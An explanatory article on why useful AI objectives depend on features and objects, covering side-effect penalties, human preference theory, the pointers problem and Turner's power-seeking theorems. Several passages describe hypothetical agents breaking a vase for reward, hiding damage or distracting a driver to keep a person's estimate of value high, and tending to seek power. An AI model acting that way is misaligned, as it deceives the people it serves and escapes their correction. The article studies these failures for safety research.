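# Why useful objectives depend on features and objects rather than whole world states

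## World states, features and objects

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that assigns a number to a situation, or to a sequence of situations, and that designers want an agent to maximise. In principle, an objective can give a separate value to every complete state of the world, down to the position of each speck of dust. The objectives that people write down, learn from examples or reuse in another building depend on much less, such as how clean the floor is and whether a vase is still standing. This difference matters for research on side effects, which are changes that an agent causes but that its task does not require and its objective does not count. To discourage side effects, designers have to measure change, so they have to choose a description of the world to measure it in.

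The usual example is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of ways machine learning systems cause accidents, describes a hypothetical office robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In this section, the same robot is in a living room with a dirty floor and one vase.

### The decision process

A state $s$ describes the room at one moment, including where the robot is, which patches of floor are dirty and what condition the vase is in. A world state describes the room completely. At each step the robot takes an action $a$, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function $R(s)$ gives the robot a number at every step, based on the state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now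 by $\gamma^t$. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect by following it from the starting state $s_0$:

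$$V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

The action value, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for a robot that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step on which the floor is clean, with $\gamma=0.9$. A short route past the vase gets the floor clean from step 5 onwards but breaks the vase at step 3. A longer route spares the vase and gets the floor clean from step 8 onwards. The Q-value of starting on the short route is $0.9^5/(1-0.9)\approx 5.90$, and that of starting on the long one is $0.9^8/(1-0.9)\approx 4.30$. The robot therefore takes the short route and breaks the vase, since the vase does not appear in $R$.

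### Features and weights

A feature is a quantity that one can compute from the world state and that leaves most of it out. A feature map $\phi$ turns a state into a list of feature values, and a linear objective multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s)$$

For the room, let $\phi_1$ be 1 when the floor is clean and $\phi_2$ be 1 when the vase is intact, and 0 otherwise. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the fact that the weights on such features factor out of the expected discounted sum of rewards. The value of a policy is therefore $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The short route has totals of 5.90 for the clean floor and 2.71 for the vase, which stays intact for only three steps. The long route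 has totals of 4.30 and 10. With the weight on the floor fixed at 1, the robot prefers the long route when the weight on the vase exceeds $1.60/7.29$, or about 0.22. Changing this one weight is enough to correct the robot's behaviour, without revisiting the states one by one.

Suppose that thirty yes/no facts describe the room completely, such as whether the lamp is on, the door is open or the vase is intact. (A real room needs vastly more.) These facts can combine into $2^{30}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ states. A free objective, one that may give any number to any state, needs a number for each. A designer who supplied one per second, day and night, would finish in 34 years, and a thirty-first fact would double the time. A linear objective over the same facts needs thirty weights, and the extra fact adds one more. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) notes that, in general, the number of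 states is exponential in the size of the task's description.

Thirty weights can express fewer objectives than a billion numbers can. For example, they cannot make an intact vase matter only when it holds flowers, because that depends on two facts jointly. A designer can add a combined feature, "intact and holding flowers", but a feature for every pair of facts would add 435 weights, and a feature for every combination of facts would bring back the billion numbers. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each pair of state and action, a linear objective can be any reward function. So the claim that objectives depend on features is trivial unless the features are few compared with the states. A feature-based objective does not have to be linear. It may combine its features in any way, provided that it gives the same value to any two states with the same feature values.

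A feature-based objective is still a function of the world state, because applying $\phi$ and then the weights gives each of the 1.07 billion states a value. The claim is about which functions of the world state people and learning algorithms can use. It leaves open whether some ideal objective would need every detail.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state, action and next state. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one of the states. A reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so a policy that fails the task by taking the same action everywhere is optimal too. Rewards that depend on the whole history might avoid this problem, but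 Abel and colleagues doubt that they are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

### Objects

A fixed list of facts about the room has one entry for "the vase", so it cannot describe the neighbours' room, which has two. A description built from objects can include any number of vases. An object is a part of the world that a modeller treats as one thing, with a class and with attributes that can change over time.

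*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) formalizes this idea for reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward. Its object-oriented Markov decision process (MDP) starts with a set of classes. Each class has a list of attributes, and each attribute has a range of possible values. Every object is an instance of one class, and its state assigns a value to each of its attributes. The state of the whole environment is the union of the states of its objects. In the living room, the class Vase might have a position and a yes/no attribute "intact", and the class Robot might have a position. "Number of intact vases" is then a feature whose definition stays the same however many vases the room contains.

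Diuk and colleagues also describe change at the level of classes. A relation, such as one object touching another on its north side, either holds or fails between two objects. An action taken while certain relations hold changes an attribute. They tested the idea on Taxi, a standard grid puzzle in which a taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. An agent that has learned that driving north into one wall does nothing can apply the lesson to all 26 walls. They compared this agent with one that used separate state variables, such as the taxi's coordinates, without grouping them into objects. Both had to learn an optimal policy for six test positions, first on a small grid and then on a larger one, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

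| | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.40 |
| Steps of experience, separate variables | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| Steps of experience, objects | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |
| Computing time per step, separate variables | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 |
| Computing time per step, objects | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 |

Using objects greatly reduced the experience needed to explore the larger grid, but computing time per step grew faster than the number of states, as the last row shows. The method also assumes that each action has a deterministic outcome.

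The experimenters supplied the classes and relations. In a second test, on the Atari game Pitfall, the agent learned to cross the first screen after 494 actions, but a hand-made rule that grouped pixels by colour had already picked out the man, the logs and the ladders. Sixteen years later, *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) still took the object description as prior knowledge and left learning it to future work.

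The Taxi experiment is also limited as evidence about objectives because it concerns predicting what the world will do, and terms that work well for prediction might work poorly for describing value. In the 2008 formalism, the reward can be an arbitrary function of state and action. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) uses a simplified version in which the reward also has object structure. The total reward is a sum with one term per object, and each term depends on that object's relations to the others.

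### Four tasks for an objective

Restricting an objective to features and objects is supposed to make it easier to write, learn, compute and transfer to a new environment. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy observes that a complex domain may have infinitely many states, which makes it impractical to specify an objective state by state. His easy example is chess, where the reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for everything else. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but this objective fits on one line because it depends on a single feature, the result. Most tasks are harder to specify. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently and list what matters in highway driving (following distance, speed, choice of lane, pedestrians), but they did not believe they could confidently specify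 a reward function for driving well. Features reduce how many numbers a designer must supply, but the designer still has to decide what those numbers should be.

That difficulty is the reason to learn the weights instead. Abbeel and Ng did so by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert. Their method looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's, and they proved that it suffices to watch

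$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $k$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ the shortfall one will accept and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure. The number of states does not appear. In one experiment they divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. Had each of the 16,384 cells been its own feature, the same formula would ask for about 440 times as many demonstrations (taking $\delta=0.05$). The formula is a guarantee and not a measurement, but the experiment pointed the same way: a few demonstrations brought the agent close to the expert, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions needed.

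The grid was an easy test, though, because Abbeel and Ng built the true reward from the same 64 regions they gave the agent as features. When the features can't fully express the true reward, the method's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest reward error in any state. Their driving simulator better shows what a fixed set of features can do. With fifteen features and two minutes of demonstration per driving style, the method imitated both a careful driver and one who tried to hit as many cars as possible. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the careful driver and 0.234 for the other. There was no true reward to score these results against, and the experimenters chose the final policies by inspection.

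Part of the computational difficulty is storing a table with a billion entries. Planning is harder, because the agent needs values as well as rewards. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, 2011) approximates the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which involves only a few variables. This made it possible to run experiments on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states, about as many as 133 yes/no facts produce. However, a compact description of the problem does not guarantee a compact exact solution, and the computation that exact methods require can still grow exponentially. For example, a reward that depends only on the vase can have a value function that depends on the robot, the dog and the open window, since all of them affect whether the vase survives.

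A value table for one house has no entries for another house, because the two share no states, but a feature such as "vase intact" applies in both. Planning researchers have long wanted this kind of reuse. In *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) set out to carry plans to new but similar environments with little or no replanning. In *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Marom and Rosman (2018) report an object-based framework that carries learned transition dynamics to new tasks without further training.

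Still, an objective that is well defined in two houses may not produce the wanted behaviour in both. Abel and colleagues proved that, even when several environments share the same states and actions, a task can be expressible by some reward in each environment without any single reward expressing it in all of them. The feature applies in the second house too, but whether the weight of 0.22 also works there depends on the detour in that house.

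### Impact measures and auxiliary goals

A designer who foresees the broken vase can give it a weight. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that nobody can list every possible disruption. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, so the robot will wreck it for the slightest gain on its task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, raises the same problem and calls for a general heuristic against side effects.

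An impact measure is a penalty, added to the objective, that discourages large or unneeded changes to the world, including changes the designer never thought of. Amodei and colleagues hoped that such a penalty might transfer between tasks more easily than the main goal of each task, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also noted that someone has to define "change", and that the definition may be very sensitive to how the state is represented. A spinning fan changes constantly if the state records the angle of its blades, but does not change if the state records only that the fan is on.

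An auxiliary goal is an extra objective that the agent does not pursue but that can be used to measure how its actions change what could be achieved. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the researcher Alex Turner described the question behind his penalty as how much the agent is changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. That ability is measured by attainable utility, the highest expected score on a given objective that the agent could reach from its present situation. Suppose the cleaning robot's auxiliary goal is "flowers standing in the vase". If the vase breaks, the goal's attainable utility drops to zero, and a penalty on the drop gives the robot a reason to take the longer route. If the auxiliary goal were "lamp switched on" instead, breaking the vase would not change its attainable utility.

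## Human preferences over properties and modelled things

Designers want an impact measure to protect the things people care about, so they need some account of what human preferences depend on. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, mostly takes preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, try to explain them by proposing that a person compares options only by the few properties that matter to them at the time.

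### Salient properties

Suppose a person is choosing a flat. Each flat either has or lacks a property such as being quiet. Dietrich and List call a property motivationally salient when the person focuses on it, consciously or not, in forming a preference. Let $M$ be the set of salient properties and $M(x)$ the ones among them that option $x$ has. Two axioms connect $M$ with preferences:

1. If $M(x)=M(y)$, the person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$.
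2. If more properties become salient, and neither $x$ nor $y$ has any of them, the person's preference between $x$ and $y$ stays the same.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, illustrate the second axiom with a diner who begins to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux. That should not affect the diner's choice between two dinners without wine. If it does, they argue, some other property has become salient too, such as how sophisticated the food is. (This defence makes the axiom hard to refute, since one can nearly always find such a property.)

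From the axioms they prove that a single ranking of bundles of properties, the weighing relation, generates the person's preferences whatever happens to be salient:

$$x\succsim_M y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M(x)\ \geq\ M(y)$$

The left side means that the person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ when $M$ is salient. The right side means that the bundle $M(x)$ ranks at least as high as $M(y)$ in the weighing relation.

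The proof must show that a person cannot rank two bundles of properties one way when $M$ is salient and the opposite way when $M'$ is. If the same two bundles arise in both cases, all their properties belong to both sets. Dropping from $M$ the properties not in $M'$ therefore removes only properties that neither option has, so by the second axiom the ranking stays the same. The same holds for dropping from $M'$ the properties not in $M$. Both rankings must then match the ranking when only the shared properties are salient, where the first axiom makes options with the same bundle interchangeable. Because the argument relies on this shared case, the theorem assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, their overlap can be too.

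In the flat-hunter's case, suppose flat A is near work and quiet, B is near work but noisy, and C is quiet but far from work. Suppose also that the weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then quiet alone, then nearness alone, then neither.

| Salient properties | Bundle for A | Bundle for B | Bundle for C | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | A, B and C tie |
| Near | near | near | – | A and B tie, then C |
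| Quiet | quiet | – | quiet | A and C tie, then B |
| Near and quiet | near, quiet | near | quiet | A, then C, then B |

A person who thinks only about the commute prefers flat B to flat C. After a week of bad sleep, quiet also becomes salient, and the same person prefers C to B. The feature map $M$ has changed, while the flats and the weighing relation have stayed the same. Here $M(x)$ is a list of yes/no features of $x$, and the weighing relation is a fixed objective over such lists. Dietrich and List suggest a similar reading, in which people have stable preferences over options as they perceive them, and the context determines what they perceive.

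On this account, if at most three properties are ever salient, a person's preferences sort the options into at most $2^3=8$ levels, however many options there are. Dietrich and List say observers could test this limit, but they report no experiment.

The two axioms do not guarantee that the weighing relation ranks bundles by a sum of weights. Dietrich and List need a stronger axiom to make the relation separable, meaning that adding the same property to two bundles never changes their order. They decline to defend this axiom in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are salient. Linear objectives are always separable, so a linear objective could not make the vase matter only when it held flowers.

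The weighing relation can even be circular. Dietrich and List describe a market with three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer may rank fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast, and still rank these cars consistently whichever properties are salient, because no car has only one of the three. But if the dealer also stocked a car that was only fast, one that was only big, and one that was only environmentally friendly, the buyer could not rank the new cars consistently when all three properties were salient. Preferences that are consistent over the options in one place may therefore be impossible to extend consistently to the options in another.

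The account also depends on knowing which properties are salient. Dietrich and List leave that question to psychology, but offer some candidate conditions. A person who never distinguishes worlds with an even number of grains of sand from those with an odd number cannot care about the difference. A policy maker may know in the abstract that invading an oil-producing country leads to war, but not be moved by this without understanding what a war involves.

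Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, finds this uninformative, though he otherwise likes the theory as a more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, an established method that values options by combinations of attributes. Suppose a person prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the only salient property is cup colour predicts the same choice as a model based on taste until somebody serves coffee in a blue cup. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn features from observed choices, since choices made in one environment may fit several feature maps that predict different choices in another.

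A classical decision theorist could instead keep the person's preferences fixed and describe the options in more detail. On this account, the flat-hunter switched from B to C after learning something about what living in B would probably be like. Dietrich and List object that such learning only rules possibilities out, so it cannot easily explain why some people switch back and forth. They also find it psychologically implausible that people hold beliefs and preferences about as many detailed outcomes as this account requires.

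### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem of detail in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Ideally, each state would specify everything that could matter to the agent for the rest of their life. Savage called this full description the grand world. In practice, people reason about a small world, which lumps many grand-world states together. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is wondering about the sixth. The cook considers only two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten.

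Savage thought it ridiculous to expect people to use the grand world, since nobody could even plan a picnic that way. But he could not state criteria for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, with no sharp general rules.

A bad choice can do more than lose detail. In a small world, "owning a convertible" may count as a final consequence, though how good it is depends on facts that the description leaves out. Suppose a person thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely, and every prize on offer is worth twice as much to them in a dry summer. An analyst who gives each prize one fixed value will infer from the person's bets that they assign a dry summer a probability of

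$$\frac{0.5\times 2}{0.5\times 2+0.5\times 1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

instead of one half. The bets are consistent with each other, so nothing in them reveals the mistake. Savage recognized that a small world could satisfy his axioms and still give probabilities that disagree with the grand world. He thought the danger remote but admitted that he had no usable test for it.

Richard Jeffrey's later decision theory avoids this dependence on the description. Aronowitz explains in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an act has the same value in Jeffrey's theory however one divides up the possibilities, because the value of a coarse possibility comes from the values of the finest ones inside it. But this helps only an agent that has values for the finest possibilities, which amounts to scoring every world state separately.

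Aronowitz argues that the values of limited agents, such as people, lie partly in how they divide the possibilities. Her example is Masha, an atheist raised in a religious Jewish household, who still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. If Aronowitz is right, a designer who chooses a feature map is making a choice about values before setting any weights.

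### Caring about things in a model

In Dietrich and List's formalism, each option either has or lacks each property. In practice, people often can't check whether an option has a property, and they only infer much of what they care about. Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in the model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, which means the person infers them from the senses instead of observing them directly.

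Wentworth claims that human values are functions of these latent variables. They are not functions of complete low-level world states, since people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, or of sense data, since people want others to be happy and not just look happy.

Wentworth's agent never has to calculate its total utility. It only needs to compare how its available actions would change the variables, so its utility can include the happiness of people it will never meet or think about. An observer can't learn such values from the agent's behaviour, because none of its choices affect those people. Asking the agent to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve this. In Wentworth's example, a person shown such pictures overlooks a genocide that never made the news, and ranks worlds lower if mass graves appear in news photographs. An AI system could conclude that the person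 prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model. Trees are a fairly easy case because they form a repeating pattern, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. Ghosts are harder because a person who believes in them may want them to really be happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what the person wants. An AI system that relies on the person's model will then share the person's mistakes, while one that relies on its own, better model may have no variable for what the person values.

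Let $X$ stand for the variables in a person's model and $u(X)$ for the utility the person assigns to them. The person can only estimate $u(X)$, as the expected utility $\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid o]$ given their observations $o$. The difference matters for impact measures. Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that people judge the size of an impact by the change in their attainable utility, not by the change in the world state. In a comment on the essay, Wentworth asked whether an agent should then preserve attainable values of $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$ or of $u(X)$ itself.

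Suppose a person values an intact vase at 1 and a broken one at 0, and keeps the vase in a closed cupboard. If the cleaning robot breaks it and nobody notices, $u(X)$ drops from 1 to 0, while the person's estimate of $u(X)$ stays at, say, 0.99. A robot designed to preserve the estimate therefore has a good reason to keep the cupboard shut, but no reason to protect the vase. If its designers can specify which object they mean, they can instead design it to preserve $u(X)$, which requires protecting the vase.

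Neither version works for ghosts. A robot that preserves the estimate of their happiness could stage signs of contented ghosts, and nobody can say which actions would preserve the happiness itself, because ghosts do not exist. Turner replied with another case in which preserving the estimate fails. The system distracts a driver who would otherwise realize that the car is heading for a cliff, because that realization would lower the driver's estimate. Turner accepted that the formalism was not good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

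According to one reply to *The Pointers Problem*, when something people value turns out not to exist, an AI system should learn and follow people's own views about what to do, rather than a general solution imposed by designers. People have often made such discoveries, and they consider some ways of dealing with them better than others. Their views give the system a more sensible target than the nonexistent things themselves, such as ghosts, but the system still has to find out how people would want it to handle a discovery they have not yet made.

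### When the model changes

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and its goal may refer to them. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the old goal may not be well defined in the new terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Losing one's belief in ghosts is a small example. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, and de Blanc argues that designers need a well-defined procedure for doing so.

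People have adapted to changes of this kind before. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who also commented on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gives the example of land ownership. Before aircraft, a landowner's property extended upwards indefinitely, but nobody needed to say how far, so people effectively thought of land as two-dimensional. When air travel began, height started to matter, and people revised the concept of land ownership to better serve their other values.

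Before aircraft, the rule that landowners own the ground and the air just above it would have settled ordinary disputes between neighbours in the same way as the rule that they own everything up to the sky. Once there were aircraft, the second rule made every plane passing over someone's land a trespasser. As with the coffee cups, past cases could not determine which feature people had cared about, so people had to decide.

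Sotala argues that people form concepts as tools for meeting their needs. A pile of money fifty steps ahead and one fifty steps behind both count as "within reach" because a short walk leads to either. Money on the moon and money at Alpha Centauri both count as "unreachable". Moving the pile from the moon to Alpha Centauri changes the world state a great deal, but it doesn't change what the person can buy. If concepts come from needs, a person whose ontology fails could in principle build a new one from the same needs. Sotala adds that people may also come to value some of their means for their own sake, in which case they could not work everything out again from scratch.

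Turner was puzzled about how this would work during a crisis. To choose a new ontology, the person seems to ask whether it will fulfil their core values, at a time when those values seem undefined. Sotala answered that the core values are probably feelings, such as being loved or being safe, which most crises don't affect. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's claim that people care about how things actually are, because if people ultimately want feelings, the robot that stages contented ghosts has done nothing wrong.

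Another commenter on the essay argues that a change of ontology does not make concepts like "cat" or "vase" meaningless, because they "just get translated" into the new one. This seems right for vases, since people who learn that a vase consists of atoms can still tell which vases are broken. But in the land example the translation required a choice, and for ghosts there may be nothing to translate into. The reply is therefore most convincing for ordinary physical objects, which are also the things a household robot is most likely to damage.

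### Whether other minds would choose the same features

Translation between an AI system's concepts and a person's would be easier if different minds tended to form the same ones. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview from 2022, he divides it into three claims:

- Many kinds of agents in our physical world will converge on roughly the same abstractions.
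- These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
- They mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance.

For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

Wentworth's informal evidence includes how quickly children learn words. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible million-bit images. A learner with no prior expectations about concepts would need about that many labelled images to learn which ones show an apple, while a baby needs one or two. This shows that humans must start with strong expectations about concepts, but not that a machine would share them. Wentworth also notes that good performance does not guarantee familiar concepts, since an optimal system could scramble its inputs internally and unscramble its outputs. He expects the convergence to come from selection for strategies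 that still work when the data change a little.

Wentworth's telephone theorem supports part of the third claim. In a world where things directly affect only what is near them, the only information that stays relevant over very long distances is information that passes along almost perfectly at each stage, because noise wipes out the rest. As of the interview, the theorem did not address which agents would converge, or how many.

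Suppose an agent observes the state of the living room, but can only pass a short message to the part of itself that chooses an action. Two agents share an abstraction, in a minimal sense, if they want their messages to carry the same information. Suppose also that the floor is either clean or dirty, the vase is either intact or broken, and the message is one bit long. An agent deciding whether to mop wants the bit to encode the state of the floor, while an agent deciding whether to buy a new vase wants it to encode the state of the vase. A two-bit message can encode both.

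The same disagreement can arise beyond this room. For any division of the states into $k$ groups, suppose that an agent has at least $k$ actions and exactly $k$ possible messages, and that each group has a different correct action, worth 1, with all other actions worth 0. The agent then does best when the message reports which group the state is in. So every coarse-graining is the best one for some goal, and agents with arbitrary goals will not converge on the same one.

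In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that every utility function ranks one message at least as high as another if and only if one could produce the second by scrambling the first or adding noise to it. Neither the floor bit nor the vase bit is a noisy version of the other, so Blackwell's condition does not rank them. Recent work on natural abstractions extends this theorem to study when many goals, though not all, favour the same message, assuming that agents make the best possible use of whatever message they get. Weak forms of agreement need only weak conditions. Strong agreement exists in some examples but not in others, and it can hold at one message length and fail at another, so a more capable agent does not necessarily just add detail to the abstractions of a less capable one.

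Wentworth hopes that a good theory of abstraction would also provide a measure of impact, since people care about large-scale things and not about how air molecules move. One commenter on Turner's essay expected any useful agent's own model to supply such a measure automatically, because the model would ignore displaced air and give weight to humans. The one-bit model gives a reason to doubt this. A robot whose only goal is a clean floor would use its bit to record whether the floor is clean, and an impact measure built on that bit would not detect a broken vase.

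## A gridworld of shapes: which objectives a designer can write

Some actions change the attainable utility of nearly every goal. A robot that drives down a staircase it can't climb can no longer do most of what it could have done upstairs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. They call this seeking power. An agent has power in a state if the utility it can attain from there is high on average over a wide range of reward functions. The theorem formalizes instrumental convergence, which Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes roughly as the idea that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals.

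"Most reward functions" here means most ways of assigning a number to each complete world state. In 2022 Turner pointed out that nobody could write most of these functions down. He argued that meaningful objectives will be "featurized in some sense", and worked out what happens to the theorem when it covers only such objectives.

### Reshuffled objectives

The theorem compares an objective with its reshuffled versions, which assign the same values to different states. Turner objects that the reshuffled versions of a sensible objective are rarely sensible. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, a football-playing system for scoring a touchdown, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. If the values for the cube were reshuffled, the hand might earn its reward for one scramble and nothing for another that differs by a single turn. No simple rule based on observed features would generate such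 a reward.

Simple rules are rare in the room with thirty yes/no facts. A reward of 1 for a clean floor gives a 1 to half of the room's states and a 0 to the other half. A few ways of reshuffling these values are just as simple, such as a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on. Nearly all the others scatter the ones over the states with no pattern, and the shortest description of such a reward is a list of its value for every state, which takes about 134 megabytes.

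So a claim about what most objectives would lead an agent to do may be true only because of objectives that no designer would use. To fix this, Turner reshuffles the weights on features instead of the values of states.

### Three shapes

Turner's example is a world with six squares. The agent starts in the middle. A plain square to the left leads to a triangle, and a plain square to the right leads to a circle and a star. At each step the agent either stays put or follows an arrow, and once it has chosen a side it can't come back. It maximises its average reward per step over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. It can settle in two squares on the left and three on the right.

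First let the reward give a separate number to each square. The right side contains a full copy of the left side, since one can pair the two plain squares with each other and the triangle with the circle. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general rule for such cases. If the larger set of outcomes contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller set, then each objective that favours the smaller set has $n$ reshuffled versions that favour the larger one, and no two objectives share a version. The larger set therefore does at least as well under a fraction of at least

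$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the reshuffled versions of any objective. There is only one whole copy here, because three places don't contain two separate pairs, so the guarantee is 1/2. (Direct counting does a little better. If the five resting places have five different values, the highest is on the right in 3/5 of the reshufflings. Turner has a conjecture that would give this figure in general.)

Now let the reward depend only on the shape that the agent is standing on. The feature map has three entries, one for each shape, and the plain squares score zero on all of them:

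$$R(s)=w_\triangle\,\phi_\triangle(s)+w_\bigcirc\,\phi_\bigcirc(s)+w_\star\,\phi_\star(s)$$

Three weights, say 10, 5 and 0, have six possible orderings.

| Triangle (left) | Circle (right) | Star (right) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The agent goes right in four of the six orderings, or 2/3, because each shape has the highest weight in two of them and two of the three shapes are on the right. Ties and negative weights can't lower the fraction for which going right is at least as good. For instance, if all three weights are negative, the agent does best on a plain square, and there is one on each side. Turner and Tadepalli list the same six orderings for a Pac-Man who can either run into a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple.

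The guarantee rises because the two plain squares must now receive the same reward. They had provided one resting place on each side, so without them the count changes from three against two to two against one.

The 2/3 is the share of orderings for which the agent goes right. It equals the probability that the agent goes right only if the designer is equally likely to give any of the shapes the highest weight, which would not be true of a designer who built this world to test whether an agent can find triangles. In a world of six squares, the designer could also write a separate number for each square. Turner uses the small world only to make the counting easy to see, and says that this much freedom is practically impossible in an environment with a trillion states.

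### When features keep the symmetry

In the shape world one can see at a glance that the right side offers more features. In a larger environment a researcher might know only that the states have a symmetry, and want to know whether the features inherit it. Turner gives a sufficient condition. Let $\sigma$ be the swap of states that exchanges the triangle with the circle and the left plain square with the right one. Let $P$ be the swap of features that exchanges the triangle entry with the circle entry. The condition is that, for every state $s$,

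$$P\,\phi(s)=\phi(\sigma(s))$$

Featurising a state and then swapping the features gives the same result as swapping the state and then featurising it. For example, featurising the triangle square gives $(1,0,0)$, and swapping the first two entries gives $(0,1,0)$. Swapping the state first leads to the circle square, whose features are also $(0,1,0)$. A plain square gives $(0,0,0)$ either way.

This is enough because swapping the weights then has the same effect as swapping the sides:

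$$(Pw)\cdot\phi(\sigma(s))=(Pw)\cdot(P\phi(s))=w\cdot\phi(s)$$

Changing the weights from $w$ to the swapped weights $Pw$ exchanges the rewards of each square on the left and its partner on the right. If the best square under $w$ is on the left, its partner has a higher reward under $Pw$ than every square on the left. The new objective uses the same features, so a designer could write it as easily as the old one.

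A feature map can easily break the condition. Suppose the designer records only whether the agent is on a triangle. The triangle square then has feature 1 and the circle square has feature 0, and with only one feature there is nothing to swap. Any positive weight on that feature sends the agent left, although the world hasn't changed.

Turner has a less obvious example, in which the features are the agent's coordinates and the reward is $w_1x+w_2y$. The agent starts at $(0,0)$. If it goes left it can rest at $(-1,0)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and if it goes right it can rest at $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$. Swapping $x$ with $y$ never turns a negative number into a positive one, so no relabelling of the features copies the left side into the right, even though the two sides look like mirror images. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here. With weights of −1 and −2, in either order, the agent can earn 3 on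 the left and only negative reward on the right. With weights of 1 and 2, it always goes right. In both cases the signs of the weights determine which way the agent goes, and reordering the weights doesn't change their signs.

Features can also weaken a tendency that is strong at the level of states. In a game with a thousand ways to end up alive and one way to end up dead, reshuffling the values of states favours survival by 1,000 to 1. If the feature map records only whether the agent is alive or dead, all thousand ways of being alive have the same features. The objective then has only two weights, and swapping them reverses which outcome it favours, so the ratio drops to 1 to 1.

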